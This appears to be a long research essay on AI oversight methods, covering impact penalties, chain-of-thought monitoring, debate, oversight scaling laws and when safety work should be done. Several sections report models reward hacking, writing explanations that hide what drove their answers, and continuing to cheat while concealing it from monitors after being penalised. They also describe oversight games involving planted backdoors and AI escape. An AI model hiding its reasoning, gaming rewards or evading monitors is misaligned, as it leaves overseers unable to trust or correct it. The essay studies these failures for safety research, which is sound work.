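*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *a*₀ is the action of doing nothing. Each *Qᵢ* is the total reward the agent could still collect for some other goal after an action, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The division puts the penalty on a common scale.

Suppose there are three other goals, and the agent could collect 10 points for each after doing nothing. Breaking the vase would change these figures to 4, 10 and 13. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.3 of the original total of 30. If λ is 5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1.5 points, which outweighs a gain of 1 point. The increase from 10 to 13 adds as much to the penalty as an equal decrease would, which discourages the agent from gaining abilities it does not need.

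Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. In one room, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck. An ordinary agent took that path, while the penalised agent took a longer one that left the crate movable. In another room, the penalised agent did not disable its off-switch. Surprisingly, the other goals could be random. Nobody had to specify that crates or switches mattered, because an irreversible change affects many goals at once. A later study, also in 2020, used a single random goal in SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, and the agent still avoided many side effects.

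Outside such simulations, it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means. For a car on the motorway, it could mean releasing the steering wheel, which is among the most harmful things a driver can do. Comparing the world with its original state also fails, because it rewards the agent for preventing changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating lunch. If the comparison is with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. An agent that had rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt could reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back. Comparing with inaction at each step avoids this, but for the car, inaction could again mean releasing the wheel.

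Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents. A set of weaker models scores each action that the agent is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. This removes the need to calculate *Q*, which is impractical for an agent with access to a computer. The strength of the penalty also adjusts itself after every decision:

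$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the harm rate the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out at 19 harmless actions for every harmful one, a harm rate of 5 percent. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run harm rate can't exceed α, even in an environment designed to cause failure, if the baseline is harmless and the overseers score every other action differently from it.

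The test used 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each: a thorough one, a moderate one and a minimal one that served as the baseline. In about half of the problems, the thorough repair contained a planted vulnerability. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed every repair. Always choosing the minimal repair solved 12 percent of the problems. Always choosing the thorough one solved 29 percent but accepted a vulnerability in 55 percent. With a target of accepting vulnerabilities in 5 percent of problems, the method met that rate exactly and solved 14.3 percent.

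The match with the target is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because the adjustment rule produces it almost regardless of their quality. Comparing the overseers with random choice is a better test of whether their scores helped the system choose useful repairs. Using the thorough repair on a randomly chosen one in 11 problems, and the minimal repair on the rest, would also accept vulnerabilities in 5 percent of cases and would solve about 13.5 percent of problems. The overseers therefore gained roughly two solved problems out of 300. At the other targets, their advantage over random choice never exceeded 1.2 percentage points.

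The method did better in a text adventure game with choices that could harm or deceive other characters. With a target of 15 percent, it reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and earned about as much reward as an unrestricted agent. The game had no action equivalent to doing nothing, so the baseline was whichever action a model rated as involving the fewest violations. This is a reasonable solution for a game, but it relies on a model that can identify violations, and impact penalties were attractive because they did not require designers to list the harms. The method also needs feedback soon after each action on whether it was harmful, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

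### Chain-of-thought monitoring

In 2022 the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing language models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, under the name "externalized reasoning oversight". Researchers had recently found that large models did better at arithmetic and logic when they wrote out the steps. But the steps were short, the models could do most tasks without them, and no one knew whether the steps reflected how a model had reached its answer.

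Models' explanations often did not reflect how they reached their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still lists this kind of after-the-fact justification among the failures of AI agents.

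Monitoring a model's written reasoning became practical with reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Developers train these models to reason at length, and on hard problems the models need the text as working memory. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model that was learning to program. GPT-4o caught about 95 percent of the reward hacking they examined, versus about 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions. A weaker model could therefore supervise a stronger one with little overhead.

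The same study found that when the team penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model continued to cheat but its reasoning no longer revealed it. Developers who want to rely on monitoring therefore have to avoid training on what the monitor finds. Anthropic's tests in 2025 also showed that when a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In July 2025, researchers from several leading companies published a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity.

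The evidence was still fairly encouraging at the end of that year. OpenAI researchers reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, had not noticeably reduced how much monitoring could reveal. But in September 2026, OpenAI wrote in its account of GPT-6 Astra that this form of monitoring was weakening.

Monitoring is likely to weaken somewhat as models improve, because it is most reliable when a model can't do something harmful without writing out how. More capable models can do more in a single step, so a plan that takes one model a page of reasoning may take a later one none. Monitoring can still be useful, because the most dangerous tasks may continue to need long reasoning. But as models become more capable, fewer tasks require written reasoning and oversight becomes more important.

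### Four causes of failure

Some methods are not yet usable because something they depend on is still missing. Microscope AI is a fairly clear example. Researchers have extracted new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so the principle works in a domain where people can test what they learn. Doing the same for economics or biology would require much better tools for reading a model's internals. Relaxed adversarial training also needs such tools, since an overseer has to recognise a dangerous model before it does anything dangerous.

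Other methods were displaced by more practical substitutes. STEM AI would have avoided teaching models about people, but general language models became good at mathematics and science while remaining useful for everything else, so developers had no commercial reason to accept the restriction. Amplification and recursive reward modelling also faced competition from more practical substitutes. Being displaced in this way does not refute a method, because a substitute that is good enough for a product may lack the property that made the original safe.

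A conceptual gap is harder to close, because more computing power does not help. Impact penalties lack a satisfactory definition of inaction, and amplification lacks an account of which tasks people can split. Verified myopia has a similar problem. A myopic model would not deceive people now to gain something later, so Hubinger thought that checking for myopia might be easier than checking for deception. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reduced some long-term reward hacking in small experiments by training models to optimise one step at a time, but nobody has specified what an inspector would have to find inside a finished model to confirm that it is myopic.

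The most troubling cause is an assumption that becomes less true as models improve. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the main example. Hubinger noticed a related weakness in amplification in 2020. An overseer made up of a person and the previous version of a model is at least as strong as the target that the new version learns to imitate. But the new version may surpass that target by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and it has to be more efficient for the method to be practical. Even an overseer that remains stronger than the model might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. A method with this kind of weakness can pass every test on current models and still be usable for only a few more years.

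## How can one tell in advance which methods will become usable?

Researchers and funders have to choose which methods to pursue before the causes of failure are easiest to identify, which is after a method has failed. AI safety has too few finished cases to show them what to look for, but other fields have a longer record of ideas that came before the tools they needed.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

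In 1960 Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at MIT, devised low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data. The sender adds extra bits so that small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. Suppose a six-bit message must satisfy three such rules, one covering bits 1 to 4, one covering bits 3, 4 and 6, and one covering bits 1, 4 and 5. The receiver gets ?01?11, with bits 1 and 4 missing. Bits 3 and 6 are both 1, so bit 4 must be 0 to satisfy the second rule. Bit 1 must then be 1 to satisfy the first rule, and the full message is 101011. Practical codes can have tens of thousands of bits, and the decoder goes back and forth between bits and rules many times.

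The work of decoding Gallager's codes grows only in proportion to the length of the message, but it was still far too much for 1960s hardware, and engineers mostly ignored the codes. In 1993 other researchers introduced turbo codes, which are also decoded in repeated passes and outperformed everything then in use. Researchers rediscovered Gallager's codes in 1996. A digital television standard adopted a version of them in 2003, and Wi-Fi and 5G now use them too.

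Gallager's codes came into use only partly because hardware got faster. Turbo codes had shown that repeated decoding worked well, but they were patented, while Gallager's codes were free to use. Someone in 1960 could perhaps have estimated when computers would be fast enough, but could not have foreseen the patent. Gallager proved in his dissertation that his codes were good at correcting errors, so the doubt was mainly about how much computation they needed.

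Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. She calls this winning the hardware lottery. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Others rediscovered its main principles a century later.

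Sara Hooker's main example in "The Hardware Lottery" is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices. In the 2000s researchers turned to graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. A Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics processors.

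In the early 1980s, researchers correctly argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware to become usable, but they did not know who would supply it. Several groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, and these failed for lack of customers. The computer games market eventually paid for the hardware.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the accelerators that most AI researchers use. Their neglect therefore doesn't show whether they are a mediocre idea or a good one that didn't suit the available hardware.

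### Measuring late recognition

A "sleeping beauty" is a scientific paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Van Raan (2004) made the first large count of them in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, partly to test some scientists' claims that their neglected papers were ahead of their time.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers with a number they call the beauty coefficient. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

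$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, *tₘ* is the year with the most citations, and ℓ*ₜ* is the height of the line in year *t*. Dividing by *cₜ* makes early citations lower the score. Suppose a paper has this five-year record:

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
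|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a score of 11.5. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. The highest score Ke and colleagues found was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

The coefficient depends on a paper's best year, so nobody can calculate its final value until that year has passed. At the end of year 3, the paper in the table had yearly citation counts of 0, 0, 1 and 2, which gave it a coefficient of 1. A paper that would never be cited again could have had the same coefficient. Ke and colleagues also note that existing models of how papers gather citations cannot predict delayed recognition, because in those models a paper either starts gathering citations early or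 never becomes highly cited.

The longer a paper goes with few or no citations, the less likely it is to become widely cited later. Van Raan found that the number of these "sleeping beauties" falls with the length of sleep *s* roughly as *s* to the power −2.7, if the depth of sleep and the later citation rate stay the same. About 15 percent as many papers therefore awaken after ten years as after five. The length of sleep matters less for papers that had a few citations during it.

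The physics counts in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) show that the chance of an awakening is low. In these counts, a paper awakens if it averages at least five citations a year in the two years after its sleep.

| Citations during the sleep | Awoke after 5 years | Awoke after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 989,205 (1 in 19,000) | 3 of 555,276 (1 in 185,000) |
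| At most one a year on average | 3,994 of 2,409,619 (1 in 600) | 871 of 1,817,650 (1 in 2,100) |

Papers that attract even a little early interest are much more likely to become widely cited later, though that interest may only reflect the paper's quality. These figures describe citations, so they don't give the odds that an oversight method will become usable. Debate, for example, attracted experiments within two years of its proposal, but there is still no public evidence that a leading developer relies on it.

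Some awakenings may mean very little, because if citations arrive at random, some papers will wake up by chance (Burrell, 2005, *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*). Chance probably doesn't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers, no coefficient exceeded 30, while some of the real coefficients were over 1,700.

"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" also reports that when a long-neglected paper starts to attract citations, they often come from outside its own field. For about 80 percent of the top 1,000 such papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Specialists may therefore struggle to predict which of their field's neglected ideas will matter.

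### Why remembered successes mislead

Features shared by Gallager's codes and neural networks may not help predict which new methods will become usable, because methods that failed may have had them too. This is hard to check because few people write histories of failures. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting".

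Suppose researchers propose 1,000 methods and 20 become usable. Suppose also that experts had called all 20 impractical, along with 780 of the 980 that failed. A method that experts called impractical then had a 2.5 percent chance of becoming usable (20 in 800), compared with 2 percent for any method on the list. The experts' doubts would therefore be a very weak sign that a method will succeed.

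A useful sign has to be more common among successes than among failures, and people must be able to check it before they know the outcome. Four candidates seem worth examining:

- The missing condition has a name and a trend that people can measure.
- The method works better as its inputs grow.
- Its central assumption becomes truer as models improve.
- A cheap check, done early, gives a good result.

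### A missing condition with a measurable trend

"Models need to get better" is too vague to track. "One run costs 100 times too much" is precise enough to support a forecast. Suppose a method costs *C* today, its users can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*gᵗ*, which reaches the budget when

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(g)}$$

If a run costs $50 million, the budget is $500,000 and the cost halves every year, the wait *t* until the run is affordable is ln(100)/ln(2), or about 6.6 years. If the cost falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the wait is 11.4 years. Doubling the starting cost to $100 million, with the cost still halving every year, adds just one year to the wait, so a forecaster should worry more about the trend than about the exact starting cost.

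The formula is too pessimistic when somebody finds a better algorithm. For influence functions, inverting the full matrix would take a very fast computer over four million years. If computing costs halved every year, it would take about 26 years before the same budget could complete the inversion in a month. EK-FAC made the full inversion unnecessary in 2023.

The formula is too optimistic for hardware that has no market. Hooker reports that a new generation of chips typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers need to expect many customers. A secure chip for verifying training, for example, has no price trend to extrapolate until someone starts selling it. A method has a clear advantage if it runs on hardware that already has a market, such as graphics processors, which improve every year because a large industry buys them.

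Human labour is different because its price rarely falls. This keeps *g* close to 1 and ln(*g*) close to zero, and the wait grows without limit as *g* approaches 1. RLHF avoided this wait because the reward model reduced the number of human judgements needed, not because the judgements got cheaper.

The formula fails completely when a method's overhead, its cost divided by the cost of running the model, is a fixed multiple. Let *M*(*t*) be the cost of running the best model in year *t*, *k* the overhead and *b* the share of the model's cost that a developer will spend on oversight. Then

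$$\frac{C(t)}{B(t)} = \frac{k\,M(t)}{b\,M(t)} = \frac{k}{b}$$

Cheaper computing does not make a method affordable if the method's cost and the oversight budget both scale with the model's cost. One measurement of zero-knowledge proofs put their overhead at 249 times the model's cost. If a developer will pay 10 percent extra for oversight, the proofs cost 2,490 times too much. If costs halved every year, the affordability formula would give a wait of about 11 years. That is correct for a developer who keeps today's model and today's budget, but by then the proofs will be needed for larger models. Making them affordable requires a lower overhead, through either a better proof method or hardware that speeds up proofs more than it speeds up models.

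### Better results from larger inputs

In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed a machine translation workshop a chart in which accuracy rose with every doubling of the training text. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall the audience's alarm in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. Academic researchers kept improving translation with knowledge of grammar, which helped when data was scarce, and Google tested the promising methods at industrial scale. Yet Google's statistical system was still essentially a table of phrases when neural networks replaced it. Saphra and colleagues conclude that the work on grammar produced no lasting inventions.

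A single good result is weak evidence of how a method will do later. Researchers can learn more by running the method at three or four sizes and plotting its advantage over a simple alternative. If the advantage shrinks as the inputs grow, the method is probably compensating for a temporary shortage of those inputs.

The researcher Stephen McAleer applies similar reasoning to alignment. Noam Brown, who gave the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on McAleer's behalf, said McAleer thinks that oversight must improve with computing power because the models do. One of McAleer's proposals is to train a grader to recognise reward hacking while another model learns to fool it. More computing power makes both models stronger. But the grader needs examples with known answers, and Brown warned that it might be robust only on tasks similar to those examples.

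Whether a method will become usable also depends on which input grows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. It beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 percent with two stronger judges. The paper presents this pattern as an advantage, since scalable oversight is for judges much weaker than the models they oversee. That is reasonable if the judge stays weak, as a person would. If developers replace the judge with a better model every year, the method's advantage could disappear. These results come from a single pair of models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

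### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the ability of both sides. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. For each game they gave every model one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. Elo is the chess rating system, which works on the same principle as the reward model's scores in RLHF:

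$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. The team then plotted these game ratings against general ability, measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. The expected curve is flat for models too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once a model plays as well as possible.

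They used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the rules favour the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally able. A single step across the whole gap succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three equal steps, each succeeds 82 percent of the time and all three succeed 56 percent of the time.

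The table gives the estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer through discussion | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two answers that models argue for | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
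| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Overseer | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debaters at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. Debate's much higher estimate doesn't show that it works better than the other games, since random play almost never wins those.

More encouragingly, overseers benefited more than their opponents from general ability in three of the four games. In Debate and Wargames, the opponents' ratings hardly rose. Yet the estimate for Wargames is the lowest, so a favourable trend is not enough if the overseer starts far behind. The unfavourable trend in Backdoor Code may be temporary. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Once every model can write a working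 backdoor, opponents will no longer improve in this way.

The estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of less than 300 points. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, which the best models of 2026 far surpass. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the straight lines continue, although their own theory predicts that they eventually flatten, and that the steps are independent, so a failure of oversight at one step does not carry over to the next. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, which may differ from deceiving for reasons of their own. I would use the study as a template for measuring trends and put little weight on its percentages.

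### An assumption that becomes truer

Most oversight methods depend on assumptions about models, which progress can make more or less accurate. Machine-checked proofs depend on someone being able to write the proof, which gets easier as models improve. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, which may become less true.

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a method will become more or less usable as models improve. McAleer expects capable models to eventually outsmart the smaller, more trustworthy models that monitor them, but Brown thinks smaller monitors may keep working because monitoring is the easier task. Engels and colleagues' method could help settle such disputes for particular tasks, since it measures how quickly monitors and the models they monitor improve.

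A method may also rest on several assumptions, only some of which are becoming more realistic. Debate needs models that can sustain an argument, and models are getting better at this. It also needs a judge who can follow the argument, and people are not improving at that. Hooker's account suggests looking at the weakest assumption instead of the average, since a single missing factor can make an idea fail.

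Some of a method's assumptions depend on who carries it out. Theorists have suggested that a jury would make debate safer, because a debater would find it harder to exploit the errors of several different judges. Carro and colleagues tested this with groups of three to seven judges. Weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. No arrangement significantly helped groups of AI judges of any size. In groups without diversity, outnumbered AI judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In diverse groups the pattern was reversed. A jury works only if its members make different mistakes, so replacing people with many copies of one model could remove the benefit even though the method would look the same.

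### A cheap check

The best-developed check that needs few resources comes from Elasky and colleagues. Before anyone runs a debate, they propose testing whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge will check what the critic says. A developer needs only a modest set of problems with known answers to run both tests.

The check matched the outcome in all five pairs of models, but the team derived it from those same five pairs. Debate helped in three of them, and a measure unrelated to the outcome that also singled out three pairs would pick the right three one time in ten. The team also considered at least two other measures, the judge's raw ability and the difference between the critic's skill at solving problems and at checking them, and neither matched the outcomes. With three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one matches by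 luck is about 27 percent. The transcripts do support the explanation, but the check hasn't yet predicted a result in advance.

It would also miss some influences on the result, such as the choice of prompt. For the larger pair of Qwen models, debate improved the judge's score by 14.0 percentage points with the team's main prompt and by 7.3 with a simpler one.

Saphra and colleagues say that efficiency improvements usually hold at every scale, so researchers can develop a faster algorithm on inexpensive hardware. In the history of machine translation, however, accuracy improvements on small datasets often disappeared on large ones. By this reasoning, a small experiment is good evidence that an oversight method will be affordable and weaker evidence that it will work on a much more capable model. Comparing the method early on with an older, simpler technique is also useful.

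### Applying the signs to known cases

The table applies the four signs to methods at a date when people had some evidence but did not know the outcome.

| Method and date | Condition with a measurable trend | Better with larger inputs | Central assumption over time | Cheap check | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 2017 | Partly: language ability | Yes | Less true | Passed | In use |
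| Influence functions, 2020 | Yes: computing power | No | Less true | Failed on large image models | Runs on large models, accuracy uncertain |
| Debate, 2020 | Partly: ability to argue | Unknown | Mixed | Failed with human debaters | Experimental |
| Impact penalties, 2020 | No: lacks a definition of inaction | Unknown | Unclear | Passed in simulated rooms | Experimental |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring, 2023 | No | Unknown | Less true | Failed | Practical, but weakening |
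| Sparse autoencoders, 2024 | Yes: computing power | Yes | Unclear | No comparison with simple classifiers yet | Run on large models, usefulness disputed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of outputs, 2024 | No: overhead is a multiple | No | Unaffected | Passed on small models | Too expensive for routine use |

Someone relying on these signs would have been roughly right about the proofs, and perhaps about debate, but would have misjudged most of the other methods in some way. In 2020, three of the four signs counted against influence functions, and none covered the possibility that researchers would change the question the method was meant to answer, as they did in 2022.

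The trend in computing power and the results from larger dictionaries correctly suggested that researchers would be able to run sparse autoencoders on large models, but they did not show that simple classifiers would beat the method on practical tasks. A measurable trend is evidence about whether researchers will be able to run a method, but they still have to test whether it is useful.

Checks that needed few resources overestimated the prospects of some methods and underestimated those of others. Impact penalties passed because they were tested in a simulated room, where an agent has an obvious way to do nothing, unlike on a motorway. Chain-of-thought monitoring failed its check in 2023, but that result no longer applied once reasoning models arrived a year later.

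RLHF, the most awkward case, assumes that people can judge a model's outputs. It was predictable in 2017 that this would become less true, and it did, but RLHF was still extremely useful in the meantime. A forecast that an assumption will become more or less true therefore also needs to include when.

Nobody has tested these signs as predictors. Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows how the cases turned out and can easily remember the early evidence in a way that fits. The signs also come partly from the same cases, so even a perfect match would prove little.

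A fair test would start with a list of current proposals and a written definition of "usable". Several people would independently record a verdict for each sign, then compare the verdicts with the results after about five years. They would need to be right more often than someone who answered "no" every time. For the 14 components in the 2020 proposals that Hubinger collected, that person would have been right 93 percent of the time, because only one is in use roughly as described. The figure falls to 64 percent if the four that survive in changed form also count as successes, so the forecasters would have to agree on the definition before they start.

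## Is it better to develop a method early or to wait?

Even someone who knew a method would become usable would have to decide when to work on it. Computers, models and research tools keep improving, so the same work may take much less time in a few years. In 1999, five people at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory worked out the simplest version of this choice, for scientists with a long calculation to run.

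### When a delay saves time

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power a fixed sum can buy doubles every 18 months. ("Slacking" is their word for waiting. According to a footnote they wrote the paper in two days, but the mathematics is sound.) Suppose a job would take *N* months on a computer bought today. If the team waits *s* months before buying one, the job finishes after

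$$T(s) = s + N \cdot 2^{-s/18}$$

months. Waiting pays as long as each extra month of delay shortens the run by more than a month. At the start, one month of delay shortens the run by about *N* × ln(2)/18 months, which is more than a month only if

$$N > \frac{18}{\ln 2} \approx 26$$

A 20-month job becomes only about three quarters of a month shorter, so the team should start it at once. For jobs longer than 26 months, the best plan is to wait until computers are fast enough to finish the job in 26 months, which takes

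$$s^{*} = 26 \,\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{26}\right)$$

months. Suppose a simulation would take ten years, or 120 months, on a computer bought today. The best delay is about 40 months. The run then takes 26 months, so the team has its result after 66 months instead of 120. The gain is much smaller for jobs near the threshold. In the paper's own example, waiting a year to start a job of 41.2 months saves just over three months.

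The affordability formula gives the date when a run fits a budget. This calculation is for a team that can already pay for the run and wants the result as soon as possible. Both depend on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

### What the calculation leaves out

Gottbrath's team assumed that the scientists already know exactly what to compute. Researchers developing an oversight method usually don't, and they find out partly by trying. Computers get faster while an astronomer waits, but Ziegler's team had to run RLHF on language to discover that labellers reward summaries for copying whole sentences.

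Some steps also have to happen in order, and faster computers don't speed up all of them. Suppose the ten-year simulation needs three years of theory before anyone knows what to simulate. If the theorists start now, they finish in month 36, the team buys its computer in month 40, and the result still arrives in month 66. If the theorists also wait until month 40, they finish in month 76. A computer bought then completes the run in less than seven months, but the result doesn't arrive until month 82. The team should start the theory immediately and postpone only the computing.

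The calculation also has no deadline. An astronomer can still use a late result, but an oversight method that arrives a year after the system it was meant for may be useless. If the ten-year simulation has to be ready in five years, no starting date will meet the deadline, and the team has to choose a smaller job.

### Reasons to wait

In 2021 the researcher Eli Tyre examined the claim that most of the work on making advanced AI safe will happen in the last few years before such systems arrive. Researchers will then be able to use new AI tools to experiment on systems much like the ones they are worried about. Tyre thought safety research was so abstract at the time partly because there were no powerful systems to experiment on. He argued that, if the claim is right, researchers should use the earlier years to learn the relevant fields, practise the kind of experiments they will need and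 secure access to the leading companies' models, rather than wait.

Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that early work suffers from nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Hubinger's 2020 list of proposals gives this some support, since only one of its 14 components is in use roughly as he described it.

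Anthropic gave another reason in its 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, arguing that some methods, such as debate and constitutional AI, work only with large models and so can't be developed properly on small ones. Its later work suggests that this is true of only some research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to train faults out of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the best fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Small models were good enough as subjects, but the work needed a large model, Claude Opus 4.8, to run the agents that found the fixes.

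### Reasons to start early

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that some work has to wait. For example, nobody can check what a bug in a particular line of code would do before the code exists. But he objects to postponing current work until the endgame on the grounds that researchers will know more by then. They will also be in a hurry, since a less careful developer may release a system if they delay. Hiring a hundred times as many people won't make the work go a hundred times faster, because new staff need training, tools need debugging, and counterintuitive ideas can take years to win acceptance.

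Byrnes adds that researchers can have a faulty system to study and still not know how to repair it. They may hide the fault by mistake, as OpenAI did when it penalised a model for reasoning about cheating and the model went on cheating without mentioning it. Or they may discover that the whole design is wrong only when it is too late to replace it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has used a toy model to illustrate why it matters that some research cannot be divided among more people. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of uninterrupted thought, however many people are available. If advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years guarantees failure, even if it also completes all the parallel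 work. Soares used this model to criticise researchers who speed up AI development to get better systems to study. He thinks observing existing models is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts is mostly sequential.

The numbers in the model are invented, and Ord was less sure about this consideration than about any other in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. The history of debate suggests a longer delay, since seven years passed between the proposal and the second theoretical reply to obfuscated arguments, and each step depended on the one before. But very few people were working on the problem, so a larger group might have needed less time.

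The best argument for waiting is that a long sequence of ideas can start from a mistaken picture of future systems, and then all the years of work are lost. Amplification may be an example. Researchers spent years studying how people could divide up questions, and then reasoning models learned to divide up problems without human help. A reader who agreed with Byrnes's essay also pointed out that safety research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years.

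Supporters of early work can reply that some problems don't depend on how future systems turn out. Barnes and Christiano's problem comes from the rules of debate, so it would apply to any debaters that can build long arguments. The case for waiting has also weakened as the systems have come closer. In 2014 Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2040, and he advised leaving most research on specific risks until after the following decade, which has now passed. Robert Wiblin, summarizing a recent interview, gives Ord's median date for transformative AI as 2038 and adds that Ord can't rule it out within nine months.

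### Can the work be left to AI?

AI systems that do research could make waiting much more attractive. The threshold in Gottbrath's calculation is about 1.44 times the doubling time. If new tools doubled the speed of research every four months, the threshold would fall from 26 months to less than six, and postponing almost any substantial project would make sense. This applies only if the whole project speeds up, including the theory, the slow experiments and the checking.

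William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider which problems to leave to later AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Their example of work to leave is a manual search for new drugs. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, a larger search today helps only until that happens. They give three reasons not to leave a problem:

- It arises before AI is able to help with it.
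- The opportunity to deal with it closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, for example, and rival countries may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.
- Early work makes the AI help arrive sooner or improves it. People can collect specialist data, for instance, or turn a vague problem into well-defined questions.

Oversight is a clear case of the first reason, because people need a way to check an AI researcher before they can rely on its results. The method doesn't have to work for every future system. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the lower target of building AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such a system can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and that it would help with the rest of the work.

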